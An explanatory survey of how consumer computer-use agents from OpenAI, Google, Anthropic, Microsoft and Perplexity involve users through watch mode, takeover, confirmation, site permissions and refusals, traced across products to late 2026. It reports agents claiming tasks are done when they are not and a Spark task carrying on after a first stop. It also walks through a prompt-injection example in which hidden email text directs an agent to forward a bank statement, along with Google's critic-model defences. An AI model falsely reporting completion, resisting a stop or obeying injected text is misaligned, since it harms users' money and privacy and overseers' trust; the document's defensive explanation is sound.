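# Watch modes and user takeover in consumer computer-use agents

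## Computer-use agents and the points where a user can be brought in

A computer-use agent is an AI system that does tasks by reading a screen or web page and clicking, typing and scrolling. It uses the same buttons and forms as people do, so it can order groceries or book a campsite on sites that have no special support for agents. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released one such agent to subscribers in the United States (*Introducing Operator*, 2025). By late 2026, Google and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also offered agents that work in a user's browser.

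A computer-use agent can read a user's mail and spend their money, so the makers have set rules about when the user has to be present. Watch mode pauses the agent on sensitive sites when the user becomes inactive or leaves the page. In a takeover, the user operates the browser for one step, such as a login, and then hands it back to the agent. Several other safeguards are easy to confuse with these two, but a single task is enough to tell them apart. Suppose a user types, "find the electricity bill in my email and pay it." The agent has to search a private mailbox, get into an account at the electricity company, and send money that may be hard to get back.

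### The action loop

The AI model in a computer-use agent receives a screenshot and returns an instruction, such as to click at a certain point or type some text. An ordinary program carries out the instruction, takes a new screenshot and sends it back to the model for the next instruction. In OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use*, this cycle repeats until the model stops returning actions. Some agents also receive the structure of the page, as in the browser tool that Anthropic introduced in *Build production agents with computer use*.

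For the electricity bill, the first screenshot might show the inbox. The model returns instructions to click the search box and type "electricity bill". The next screenshot shows a list of messages, and the model opens one and reads the amount, the due date and the supplier's web address. It then works through the supplier's login page, account page and payment form in the same way.

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, another developer guide, calls this cycle the "agent loop" and defines it as steps that repeat without user input. The agent stops for the user only where a designer has built in a pause. A model can return several actions at once, such as a click, some typing and another click, and the program runs them all before the model receives a new screenshot. Anthropic warns that such a batch can finish a multistep action in a single turn, so developers who want human approval should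 request it before each action. If the program requested approval only between turns, one batch could enter a payment amount, press "Pay" and take a screenshot of the receipt before the user was asked.

The agent's own report of what happened is not fully reliable either. Anthropic says Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking the result. Google says in *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* that its agent may confirm a task as done when it is not. A user who comes back to the message "your bill is paid" would be wise to check the supplier's site.

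### Local and cloud browsers

An agent's access depends on which accounts are logged in on the browser it uses. When a person logs in to a site, the site and the browser share a secret, usually kept in a cookie, which the browser sends with each later request. This signed-in session spares the person from entering a password on every page. It also means that an agent using a browser that holds the cookie can use the account without the password.

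Sites can check that a person is still present. Under NIST's *Session Management*, part of the US standards agency's guidance on digital identity, a service ends a session after a fixed period or a spell of inactivity, and asks for a new login to confirm that the person has not walked away. An agent makes the inactivity check less reliable, since its clicks come from the same browser as the user's and will probably count as activity. NIST addresses a similar problem with access tokens, which let one application act in another on a user's behalf. A service must not take the token alone as a sign that the user is present.

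An agent that runs in the user's own browser, called a local browser, starts with all the user's logged-in sessions. The user is probably already signed in to their email and may be signed in to their electricity account, so the agent can begin at once. Google's agent in Chrome works this way and can reach every site the user can. The computer has to stay awake while the agent works.

A cloud browser runs on the provider's computers. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes one that keeps its own cookies and doesn't use the user's open tabs, saved passwords or existing sign-ins. The user therefore has to sign in to the mailbox and the electricity account through the agent's browser the first time. Those sessions last until they expire or the user clears them, so next month's bill may not require another login. The agent also keeps working after the user shuts the laptop or turns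 off the phone.

Where the browser runs doesn't determine whose sessions it holds, though, and products combine the two differently. The browser inside OpenAI's desktop app runs on the user's machine but keeps its own state, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. OpenAI's Atlas browser has a logged-out mode in which the agent ignores the user's existing cookies. Anthropic, by contrast, lets users copy cookies from their regular browser into the one Claude uses. In the import list, banking, email and sign-in sites are labeled and appear at the top, and every site is selected by default. If the user closes the computer during a local task, Google's assistant Gemini Spark may continue in a new remote browser without the user's sessions. On the electricity errand, Spark could then stop at the mailbox's login page until the user comes back.

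### Prompt injection

A prompt injection is text placed in a page, email or file that an agent mistakes for an instruction from its user. David C explains the weakness in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A language model takes in the user's request and the contents of the page as one run of text and predicts what comes next. It has no built-in boundary between instructions and other text, so David C thinks the flaw may never be fully fixed.

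The inbox is an obvious place for an injection. A search for "electricity bill" might turn up a stranger's message containing an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the latest bank statement to a given address before paying. A person would see nothing odd in the message, but the agent could read the instruction and follow it, with all the access that the signed-in session gives. (A forged bill with a fraudster's account number on it is an ordinary scam, which could fool the user as well.) Someone watching the screen could catch the injection only when the agent began to write an email that nobody had asked for.

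OpenAI advises developers to have the agent stop when something on the screen looks like a prompt injection, describe it to the user, and ask how to proceed. This helps only with attacks that the agent or a separate monitoring program detects.

### Five safeguards and one electricity bill

The remaining safeguards apply whether or not anything seems suspicious. They differ in what triggers them, what the user has to do, and what happens if the user is away.

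| Safeguard | What triggers it | What the user must do | If the user is away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Site permission | The agent is about to open or act on a website that the user has not approved | Allow the site, once or for good, or decline | The agent waits; under a standing approval it does not stop at all |
| Watch mode | The agent is working on a sensitive site or in a sensitive account | Stay active and keep the page in view for as long as the rule applies | The agent pauses until the user returns |
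| Takeover | The agent reaches a step reserved for the user, such as a login | Operate the browser for that step, then hand it back | The task stands still at that step |
| Confirmation | The agent is about to complete a consequential action | Check the action and approve or reject it | The action does not go ahead |
| Proactive refusal | The task belongs to a high-risk kind that the maker has ruled out for the agent, such as a bank transfer | Do it without the agent | The agent declines just the same |

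**Site permission** would apply twice on this errand, at the mailbox and at the supplier's site. By default, OpenAI's cloud browser asks before each new website. The user can instead let ChatGPT vet the addresses, or allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, the user can on some sites allow either a single action or all actions from then on. A user who allows all actions in the mailbox so that the agent can find one bill has also let it open every other message. Site permission therefore usually comes with separate approval for particular actions, and OpenAI says that allowing a site does not remove the need to review an important step.

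**Watch mode** would begin at the mailbox. OpenAI's safety document for Operator, the *Operator System Card* (2025), gives email as the example of a site where the user has to supervise. Operator paused if the user became inactive or navigated away, and the user could resume on returning. How long the user has to supervise depends on what the maker chooses as the trigger. If watch mode applies only while the agent is on a sensitive site, the user might be free to go once the agent has left the mailbox, since an electricity supplier is neither a mail service nor a bank. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI's document for Operator's successor, describes a stricter version, in which entering a sensitive account switched watch mode on for the rest of the run. The user would then have had to supervise the agent on the supplier's pages as well.

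This is the only one of the five that requires the user to be present throughout. If the agent takes eight minutes to pay a bill, a user under the stricter rule has to stay for all eight, which may be longer than paying it by hand. With takeover and confirmation, the user has to return only at one moment. They can do something else until then, provided that a notification arrives and that they don't mind the bill waiting if they miss it. 9to5Google (2026) described this pattern in Chrome, where users could visit other sites while the agent shopped but had to press the buy button themselves.

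**Takeover** would come at the supplier's login page, unless a session was already open. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes a version of takeover, in a product since withdrawn, in which the agent paused and prompted the user to take control of its browser. The agent captured no screenshots while the user typed, and it tried to resume the task once the user gave back control. Sometimes it could not, and had to restart the run or prompt the user again.

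Some companies also offer sign-in methods that require less than a full takeover. OpenAI's cloud browser shows a sign-in form that sends the username and password directly to the remote browser without exposing them to the model. Google's agent can have Google's password manager sign in, with the user's permission. All of these methods keep the password from the model, but the agent can still access the account because it continues working in the logged-in session.

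OpenAI advises developers to have the agent do all the safe work first and ask for **confirmation** immediately before the risky action, explaining what it is about to do. For a payment, that point is the payment form. Typing sensitive data into a form counts as sending it, so if the user has not yet approved that use of a card number, the agent has to ask before entering it. For some steps, the original request is enough permission. For example, a user who asks for work on a named site can approve the login in the same sentence. Payments are an exception under this guidance, and the agent has to ask at the moment of paying even if the user has already told it to pay.

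When an agent asks the user to approve a payment, stating the supplier's name, the amount and the account number lets the user notice if it is about to pay last month's bill or the neighbour's. "Shall I go ahead?" gives them almost nothing to check. The safeguard also depends on recognising when to ask. OpenAI trained its agents to ask, so if the model fails to recognise a payment, no question appears and a user who is absent cannot know that one was due. A developer can instead put the check in the surrounding program, which then holds back certain actions whatever the model does.

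**Proactive refusal** could end the errand before any of this happens. Operator declined banking transactions but would complete a purchase after asking the user. Paying a bill by card on the supplier's site looks more like a purchase, while a transfer from the user's bank would be refused, so the same request might succeed or fail depending on how the supplier takes payment. Claude in Chrome is not allowed to make purchases or financial transactions even if the user permits them, so it can find the bill but the user has to pay it. Google may ask the user to take over for the final step of a payment.

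If the user is away, the bill is still unpaid on the due date whether the agent refuses to pay it or asks for a confirmation that the user misses. After a missed confirmation, though, the user can come back, approve the payment, and let the agent finish.

### Presence and attention

Software can roughly check whether a user is present at the screen, from recent mouse movements or from whether the page is still in front, but it mostly cannot check whether the user is paying attention to what the agent does. When OpenAI launched Operator, it said close supervision would let users catch mistakes directly. That requires attention, but the mechanism OpenAI built responds to inactivity and to leaving the page. A user who moves the mouse now and then while reading a newspaper would not trigger it, and could miss the agent opening the wrong bill or forwarding a bank statement.

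Safeguards that involve the user only for a moment have a smaller version of the same gap. A click on "approve" shows that someone was present, but not that they read the amount. Typing a password into the supplier's login page requires the user to look at that page, but gives them no particular reason to go back and check which message the agent chose in the inbox.

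## OpenAI's rules, from Operator in 2025 to the cloud browser in 2026

OpenAI wrote its first rules about user presence for Operator, which it released on 23 January 2025 to US subscribers of its most expensive personal plan. It has since replaced Operator twice, launched and discontinued its own browser, and moved most of its agents' work to computers in the cloud, changing the rules with nearly every product.

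### Operator, January 2025

OpenAI decided when Operator had to involve the user by listing the tasks people might give it and the actions each task would require. It then graded them by how much harm a mistake could do and how easily someone could undo it. In one of its examples, searching for shoes harms nobody, but buying the wrong pair costs money and is a nuisance, so Operator had to ask before it completed a purchase. OpenAI judged some tasks too risky even with a safeguard. For example, it barred Operator from buying or selling stocks.

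Watch mode depended on the website instead of the action. OpenAI reasoned that a mistake could do more damage on certain sites, for example if Operator gave away private information in an email. When Operator paused on one of those sites, it displayed a warning. In its launch post, OpenAI named financial services alongside email. Operator declined banking transactions, so a user could presumably watch it look up a balance but could not have it move money.

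According to the launch post, users could also run several tasks at once by opening several conversations, such as ordering a mug in one and booking a campsite in another. Watch mode would have made this harder for tasks on two sensitive sites, because the user can keep only one page in view and the other task would pause.

Watch mode kept the user watching Operator. OpenAI also trained Operator to request a takeover for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. While the user had control, Operator did not collect or screenshot what they typed. The user could also take over at any other time, and Operator handed back control when it got stuck.

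On the electricity errand, the two rules together left the user little free time. Operator did the rest of the clicking, but the user had to sign in to the mailbox, stay while Operator searched it, sign in at the supplier, type the card number and approve the payment.

### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

On 17 July 2025 OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT as ChatGPT agent. The new agent kept Operator's visual browser, which works from screenshots, and added a text-based browser, a terminal for running commands, and connectors, which fetch data from services such as Google Drive without opening their web pages.

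According to the system card for this product, OpenAI kept watch mode and extended it to the rest of the run once the agent had entered a sensitive account. The user now had to stay in the ChatGPT conversation. OpenAI gave no reason for the extension, but it could help if an instruction injected into an email led the agent to act on a different site.

The rule was also narrower in that it applied when the agent used the visual browser. An agent that found the electricity bill through a connector to the user's mailbox would have read the same messages without meeting that condition. The same email could therefore have fallen under a stricter or a looser rule, depending on which tool the agent picked.

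OpenAI presented these rules as provisional. The system card describes watch mode as a measure "at launch" and says OpenAI "may revisit this" in light of its other safeguards and what it learned from use. Almost a year later, in June 2026, OpenAI still listed watch mode among the agent's safeguards on the product's help page, but described it more loosely as requiring supervision "on certain sites".

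By then the agent had features designed for use while the user was away. Tasks usually took between 5 and 30 minutes, and a user could set a finished task to repeat every day, week or month. The help page describes both scheduling and watch mode but does not explain what happens when a scheduled run reaches a mailbox with nobody at the screen. If watch mode worked as the system card describes, the run would pause there. OpenAI also advised against open-ended requests such as "Check my email and handle everything", although this is roughly the kind of task someone would want to schedule.

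Users still had to take over to log in, with no screenshots taken during the takeover. Cookies persisted between sessions, so users did not have to log in each time. The agent asked for confirmation before completing a purchase. OpenAI trained it to refuse transfers between financial accounts, much as it had trained Operator to decline banking transactions.

### Atlas, October 2025

Atlas was OpenAI's web browser, with ChatGPT agent built in. Operator and ChatGPT agent had both worked in a remote browser where the user had to sign in again. In Atlas, the agent could work in the user's own browser, where they were already signed in.

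Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, gave the fullest account of ChatGPT Atlas's rules at launch in a Twitter post. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes often about prompt injection, quoted and annotated the post in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*. Stuckey described a watch mode that alerted users when the agent was on a sensitive site and paused the agent if they moved to another tab. The quoted passage does not mention an inactivity check. It applies the rule to the tab with the sensitive information, whereas ChatGPT agent's rule had covered the rest of the run.

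Willison tried to trigger this by sending the agent to the code-hosting site GitHub and to an online bank, then switching to another application. The agent carried on in both cases. He tested only two sites, and he left the browser altogether instead of changing tabs, so Atlas may have still treated the tab as active. It also may not have recognised either site as sensitive. Either way, a user could have been reading something else while the agent worked in their bank account.

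The other new rule, logged-out mode, kept the agent out of the user's accounts and did not require the user to watch. Stuckey recommended it whenever a task did not need those accounts. He thought logged-in mode suited narrow tasks on very trusted sites, such as adding ingredients to a shopping cart. Willison liked logged-out mode because an agent without access to an account cannot leak its contents, but he objected that the choice between the modes left a security decision to ordinary users. Logged-out mode also could not handle tasks that needed an account, such as finding an electricity bill in the user's inbox.

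### Codex on a locked Mac, May 2026

Codex began as OpenAI's tool for programmers, and by May 2026 its desktop app could operate other programs on a Mac by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. This feature, which OpenAI calls computer use, was not available at launch in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom or Switzerland.

Codex asked for permission before using each application, and the user could choose "Always allow" to skip the question in future. OpenAI wrote that Codex "may also ask" before sensitive or disruptive actions, which is weaker than a promise to ask. Whatever the user allowed, Codex could not authenticate as an administrator, approve the Mac's security and privacy prompts, or operate terminal apps, where it might have bypassed its own restrictions.

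Users could also let Codex work after the Mac had locked its screen. Locked use was off until the user enabled it, and it let someone start a task from another connected device, such as a phone, when nobody was at the Mac. OpenAI built it in the following way:

1. When the user turns the feature on, Codex installs a plug-in that takes part in the Mac's unlocking process.
2. When a task needs an app on the locked Mac, Codex checks that the attempt to unlock belongs to an active, trusted task.
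3. If it does, Codex unlocks the Mac for a short time and covers every display, so that a passer-by sees nothing of the desktop.
4. If Codex detects the keyboard or pointer in use at the Mac, it locks the machine again and stops unlocking it automatically until the user has unlocked it by hand.

In locked use, Codex pauses when it detects activity, almost the reverse of Operator's watch mode, which paused when it detected no activity from the user. This makes sense because a person touching a locked Mac may not be its owner. But the user cannot supervise from the Mac itself, because the displays are covered and touching the mouse ends the session.

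On the same page, OpenAI advised users to "stay present for sensitive flows". It listed account, security, privacy, network, payment and credential settings, and told users to avoid tasks that need secrets unless they could approve each step. OpenAI described no mechanism that would pause Codex if the user ignored this guidance, and enabling locked use made it easy to ignore. Codex could also work in a browser where the user was already signed in, and OpenAI warned that websites may treat its clicks and submitted forms as coming from the user's account.

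### ChatGPT Work and a browser without logins, July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was rolling out ChatGPT Work, a part of ChatGPT for longer, multi-step tasks, and winding down its older agents. In *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, OpenAI gave users about a month's notice that Atlas would stop working on 9 August. ChatGPT agent also closed some time after June. On the agent's help page, OpenAI now states at the top that it is no longer available and directs readers to ChatGPT Work and its cloud browser.

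The first version of that cloud browser worked only on public pages, the simplest rule of any product here. According to OpenAI, it did not accept credentials, use password managers, sign in to websites or complete payments, and if a site required one of those steps, the task stopped. Operator would have asked the user to take over. The new browser instead returned the page or its address to the user, who had to finish the job elsewhere. It saved cookies but could not use them to sign in to websites.

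Within those limits, the user could leave while a task continued in the background. The task paused only when ChatGPT needed more information or a confirmation. Because the browser could not sign in to accounts, it could not open a private mailbox or a bank account, so most of the situations that had triggered watch mode in the earlier products could not arise.

ChatGPT could still use email by combining the cloud browser with connected apps. One of OpenAI's examples was to take a parcel's details from a connected email account and track the parcel on a public page. For the electricity errand, it could have found the bill in a connected mailbox, opened the supplier's website, and stopped at the login page.

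People who wanted an agent to work in their accounts had other options that summer. The ChatGPT desktop app had a built-in browser where the user and ChatGPT saw the same page. OpenAI told users to enter passwords in the browser, never in the chat, and to check which account was active before letting ChatGPT continue. OpenAI directed users to a Chrome extension for tasks that needed their existing sessions.

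### Sign-in and the current rules of the cloud browser

The ban on logins in the cloud browser lasted less than two months. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* dates its end to 25 August 2026. Since then the browser has been able to work in the user's accounts. As of late November 2026, OpenAI gives "Sign in to your utility account and compare plans" as an example of a suitable task.

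A general setting first determines whether ChatGPT may open a site. Its options are "Always ask", the default; "Auto approve", under which ChatGPT asks only if an address seems unsafe; and "Always allow". Users can also allow or block a particular website, which overrides the general setting. Someone could therefore use "Auto approve" for most of the web and still block their bank.

When ChatGPT reaches a login page, it pauses while a second AI model checks the sign-in request and the destination of the login details for signs of phishing, in which a fake page collects people's passwords. The user then sees a sign-in form with the website's address and a preview of the page, and can inspect the live site before typing. OpenAI's descriptions of its earlier products include no such check during takeover. A user who took over Operator's browser had to spot a fake login page themselves.

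The form hides the username and password from the model, and ChatGPT doesn't store them. If the site also requires a security code, the user enters that too, and ChatGPT continues the task in the signed-in session.

After a user signs in, the session persists in the cloud browser rather than on the device where they typed the password. In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, the reviewer signed in to two sites on an iPhone and could then use them through ChatGPT on a Mac.

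ChatGPT has to ask again in the chat before it takes a consequential action. OpenAI describes this as an action that is hard to reverse or that commits the user financially, legally or in some other way, such as making a payment or confirming a booking. When the next electricity bill arrives, ChatGPT will already have used both sites and may still be signed in, so the user might not hear about the task until ChatGPT asks to confirm the payment.

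Takeover has a smaller role in the cloud browser than it had in Operator, where users normally took over to log in or enter a card number. In the cloud browser, ChatGPT asks the user to take control from a phone or computer when it gets stuck. The user can also request a link and take over at any time. The MacStories reviewer had to take over to get past a CAPTCHA.

OpenAI promised that both Operator and ChatGPT agent would take no screenshots while the user had control. The cloud browser's help page does not repeat that promise for takeover. On that page, OpenAI advises users to enter credentials in the sign-in form and promises that the model cannot see what they enter there. That promise does not cover a user who takes over because the form has failed to appear and types a password directly into the website.

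The cloud browser keeps working after the user leaves and pauses automatically when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. These pauses depend on what the task needs next, not on whether the user is still there, and OpenAI's help page lists no exception for email or banking sites.

### Dots and Wallet, autumn 2026

OpenAI went further in this direction on 29 September 2026 with *Introducing dots*. A dot is an assistant that keeps working between conversations and can take on a continuing responsibility, such as watching for apartments within the user's budget. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reported that each dot runs on the GPT-6 Astra model, has its own cloud computer and browser, and asks for approval before sensitive actions. The user sets what a dot may do on its own. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots*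 (2026) also lists "Custom Rules" for the user's preferences and a separate check before a dot acts.

An assistant like this would be of little use if the user had to watch it work. OpenAI has instead changed what the user does at logins and payments, and the user now types less for both.

The payment rule came first, on 13 November, when OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a payment feature with a security check for every purchase. The user saves a card once. Before a dot pays, the user reviews the seller, the items, the total and the chosen card, then authorizes the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan, according to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes. A fingerprint is better evidence than a click that the right person approved. Wallet gives the shop a substitute for the card number, so neither the shop nor the agent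 receives the real one.

Wallet was first available to US Pro subscribers. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reported on 2 December that OpenAI was extending it to the cheaper Plus plan in the US. The approval step may change, because OpenAI's goal is to give agents more control over purchases in time, according to *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026).

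Since 2 December, ChatGPT dots have been able to sign in to supported websites with a saved password once the user approves, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). The password can come from ChatGPT's own password manager, from 1Password, or from the password manager on the user's phone. With 1Password, the user picks the saved login, checks the website's address and approves, and the model does not see the password. The dot then stays signed in until the session expires. OpenAI also added an Activity view that lists the steps of each task.

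The user must still take over fully for the most sensitive actions, "like changing a password or transferring money", according to OpenAI, as quoted by Xcelcor. In 2025, OpenAI trained its agents to refuse to make bank transfers. Now a dot can do the rest of the task, but the user has to make the transfer.

On the same day, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced dots for Plus subscribers worldwide and an extension to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, where Codex's computer use was unavailable at launch.

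### What each product required

The table gives the rules as OpenAI described them at each date. A user's own settings could make several of them stricter or looser.

| Product and date | On email | At login | At payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator, January 2025 | Watch mode: it pauses if the user is inactive or leaves the page | Takeover, with no screenshots | Takeover to enter card details, then confirmation; it declines banking transactions |
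| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Watch mode in the visual browser, for the rest of the run | Takeover, with no screenshots | Confirmation; it refuses account transfers |
| Atlas, October 2025 | On sensitive sites, the user has to keep the tab active | The user chooses between logged-in and logged-out mode | No separate rule in the passage Willison quotes |
| Codex computer use, May 2026 | Permission for each app | Advice to be present if the task needs secrets | Advice to be present for payment settings; Codex may ask first |
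| Cloud browser, July 2026 | No webmail; ChatGPT can use a connected email app | The task stops | The task stops |
| Cloud browser, from 25 August 2026 | Site permission | Secure sign-in form, then a lasting session | Confirmation in the chat |
| Dots, December 2026 | Approval before sensitive actions | Approval to use a saved password, then a lasting session | With Wallet, review and a fingerprint or face scan; takeover for transfers |

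The table lists no watch mode after Atlas. OpenAI's current help page for the cloud browser does not mention one, nor does its July 2026 page for the desktop app's built-in browser. The help page for ChatGPT agent still has the old description of watch mode, below the notice that the product is gone.

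## How other companies' rules compare

Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and the makers of phone agents had to settle the same questions as OpenAI: whether a fixed list of sites or a model's judgment triggers the rule, whether the user has to stay or only come back, who enters the password, who completes the payment, and whether the user can switch the rule off. The trigger matters most to a user who wants to leave, because an agent that fails to recognise a bank will not call them back. A list works the same way every time but may leave out a small credit union, while a model might recognise the credit union and still miss a large bank.

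### Google's agent in Chrome

Google's agent, auto browse, shows the user a plan before it starts. The user checks that the agent has the request and the personal details right, then clicks "Start Task". An icon marks the tab where the agent is working. If the agent needs the user, a notification appears at the top of the browser.

Chrome uses a fixed list for the most sensitive sites. Parker (2025) wrote in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that the agent needs the user's confirmation before it goes to certain sites, such as those for banking transactions or personal medical information. The check is deterministic (the same address always gets the same result), so hidden text on a page cannot make the agent skip it. Once the user has confirmed, no rule requires them to watch while the agent uses the site.

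Parker's examples don't include email, which was OpenAI's main example for watch mode. Google's current help page also mentions only "highly sensitive financial or health data" for this confirmation. Chrome might therefore search the mailbox during the electricity errand without asking for further confirmation.

Chrome's handling of consequential actions depends partly on a model's judgment. Chrome aims to ask for confirmation before it sends a message, changes the user's data, submits a web form or schedules an event. It may ask the user to take over to finalize a financial transaction, accept terms of service or create an account. The user clicks "Take over task" on the agent's tab, completes the step, and clicks "Give back task" in the chat.

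Google hedges these promises with "may" and "aims to". It says the agent could make mistakes, such as buying something without permission or asking the user to take over a step it can normally do itself.

A user's permission for Google Password Manager to handle logins can last beyond a single login. Under the heading "Gemini can sign in for you", Chrome's settings list the sites where the user has allowed automatic sign-in, and the user can delete any of them. Someone who allowed automatic sign-in to their electricity supplier's site in October may not be told about a login there in November.

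Chrome users can disable the agent by turning off "Let Gemini browse for you", but the help page describes no setting that removes the agent's confirmations or takeovers while keeping the agent on. The page says monitoring is the most important protection and tells users to be extra watchful on signed-in sites with financial, legal or medical information, but Chrome leaves it to them to follow this advice.

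### How Chrome checks the agent without the user

A person watching an agent compares what it does with what they asked for. Google has given part of this work to a second AI model, the User Alignment Critic, which checks every action before Chrome carries it out:

1. The main model reads the page and proposes an action, such as clicking a button.
2. The Critic receives information about the proposed action, but none of the unfiltered page content. It judges whether the action serves the user's stated goal.
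3. If the Critic approves, Chrome carries out the action. If it rejects the action, it sends feedback to the main model, which makes a new plan.
4. After repeated rejections, the main model can return control to the user.

The Critic's isolation protects it from prompt injection because hidden text that misleads the main model never reaches the Critic directly. If a user asked only to pay an electricity bill and an injected email caused the main model to try to forward a bank statement, the Critic should veto the message because it isn't part of the user's request. A person watching the agent would have to notice that mismatch within seconds.

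The Critic probably helps less when the page itself is false. If a fraudster has sent a forged electricity bill, paying it looks like what the user requested. A user who normally pays £90 might stop at a bill for £400 or at an unfamiliar company name. The Critic has less context than the main model, as Parker acknowledges, and may have no basis for rejecting the payment.

Google's Agent Origin Sets limit which sites the agent can use during a task. An origin is roughly a website, as identified by its address. Browsers normally stop a page on one origin from reading data on another, but an agent can get around that barrier by reading one site and typing what it found into the next. Google's design gives each task a set of read-only origins and a set of read-writable origins, where the agent can also click and type. The main model cannot add an origin to either set without approval from a gating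 function that is never exposed to untrusted web content.

Chrome can withhold everything else from the model, including an advertisement from an unrelated company on a page the agent is allowed to read. For the electricity bill, the sets might contain the mailbox and the supplier's site but not the user's bank, even if the user is signed in there. When the model writes a web address itself, Chrome allows only known, public addresses, because an attacker could have the model hide private information in an address.

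The sets do not isolate messages in the same mailbox from each other. The agent needs the mailbox to find the bill, so a malicious email could still contain instructions to forward something from the same account. The remaining protections are the confirmation before sending a message, the Critic, and a separate program that scans each page for injections.

Google first released a simpler version with only the read-writable set, and planned to adjust it after seeing how it affected users' tasks. Eight months later, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) still described the Critic and the limits on origins as central protections. Neither post says how often the Critic stops a bad action or blocks a good one, so it is hard to tell how much of a watcher's work it replaces.

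In Chrome, the agent also writes each step to a work log in the tab, and the browser's history marks the pages the agent visited. A user who was away can use these records to find out what happened, though possibly after the agent has already sent an email.

### Gemini Spark's two browsers

Chrome asks for permission the first time Google's assistant Gemini Spark connects to it on a device, and Spark then asks for confirmation before every task that involves browsing.

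In the user's own Chrome, Spark can use Password Manager to log in with permission, but after a switch to the remote browser, the user has to take over at any login page.

Stopping a Spark task can take two attempts. Clicking "Stop" in Chrome's side panel ends the local browsing, but Google says Gemini then tries to work out how to continue. It may open the remote browser, use another tool or give up. To cancel the whole task, the user has to click "Stop" in Spark's own text box. Someone who has just seen the agent open the wrong account could easily click the first button and assume they had cancelled the task.

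### Anthropic's browser and desktop agents

Anthropic lets users choose among three modes that set how often Claude requests approval. The same menu appears in the Claude in Chrome extension and the Claude Desktop app.

- **Manually approve.** In the newer side panel, Claude asks before each action. The older panel instead shows a plan that lists the websites. After approving it, the user can let Claude work on those sites until it reaches a sensitive action.
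- **Automatically approve.** Claude reviews its own actions for signs of injection or data theft and blocks those it judges unsafe. It then looks for a safer method or asks the user. If it keeps running into blocks, it goes back to asking about each step.
- **Skip all approvals.** Claude does not pause to ask, and no automatic check runs.

In the newer panel, the manual mode comes close to requiring the user to be present, because Claude waits for the user at the next click. But the panel starts in the automatic mode, which Anthropic says does not replace the user's judgment. Anthropic advises people to "stay close" when the work involves money, messages or important files, but, as with Google, this is advice rather than a requirement. The automatic review does some of the same work as Google's Critic, although Anthropic does not say in its guide whether the reviewer is prevented from seeing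 the page's text.

Some rules depend on the site. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome Safely*, Claude asks before it accesses financial sites and cannot open sites in several other categories, including known piracy sites. Anthropic says it has probably missed some sites in the blocked categories and asks users to report them.

The permissions guide is less clear about what "Skip all approvals" removes. It says that Claude doesn't pause to ask in this mode, but later says that Claude needs explicit permission "regardless of your permission mode" to enter potentially sensitive information, grant authorizations or change permission settings. The guide doesn't reconcile these statements. The conflict matters to anyone who leaves Claude at a login page, since a password presumably counts as sensitive information.

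Anthropic bars Claude from making payments in any mode. It also bars Claude from creating accounts, handling sensitive card data and permanently deleting emails or files. Claude's users have to create a new account on their own, whereas Google's agent would ask them to take over for that step and then continue.

### Microsoft's Copilot

Microsoft's first consumer agent ran in a cloud browser. Microsoft's *Copilot Actions* told users that they would have to take full control of the remote browser on certain websites, and that Copilot received no screenshots until they handed control back. Microsoft later offered a cloud agent called Web Actions, but it has also built an agent into its Edge browser, where the user may already be signed in.

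Microsoft's *Considerations for Safe Agentic Browsing* (2025) describes the rules for the first version of its agent in Edge. By default, the agent worked only on a curated list of sites and asked the user about any others. When it detected a sensitive context, such as email, banking or health, it stopped and asked for permission. A second model checked for signs that the agent had drifted from its task. In Microsoft's example, the agent paused, warned that Wikipedia might not be related to the action, and asked whether to continue.

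This last check resembles Google's Critic, except that Microsoft lets the user decide. The user may know something the model doesn't, such as why an encyclopedia would help. But the agent has to wait for an answer, and a user who left ten minutes ago may not know how the agent reached that point.

Microsoft's rules for Copilot, described on its current help page, *Browse with Copilot*, come closest to OpenAI's watch mode. On higher-risk sites such as banking or email, Copilot asks the user to "monitor the work or take control". It also asks for attention and supervision when it buys something, books a reservation, sends an email or deletes a calendar event. Microsoft does not describe a pause if the user stops watching.

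Copilot cannot use saved passwords, autofill data or the browser's wallet. If a task needs personal or payment details, Copilot asks for them, and the user can take control of the tab and type them in. But Copilot can use existing cookies, so a user who is already signed in to their bank has no password to enter and one less reason to return to the tab. Microsoft advises against using the feature for banking or card details.

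Users can choose how often Copilot asks before using a site. "Strict" makes it ask on every site. "Balanced", the recommended setting, lets it use popular, trusted sites without asking, and "Light" lets it act on most sites without asking. It is unclear from the page whether "Light" also removes the requests to monitor banking and email.

### Perplexity's Comet

There is less public evidence on Comet, the browser made by the AI search company Perplexity. In November 2025, Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, announced that Comet's assistant would ask permission before it acted for the user. ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant* gives logging in and completing a purchase as the main cases. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agents hosted at MIT, records that Comet's users can follow its steps and pause or stop it at any time. These accounts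 suggest that Comet returns to the user at set moments, but it is unclear from them who types the password and whether a user can turn off the permission requests.

### Phone agents

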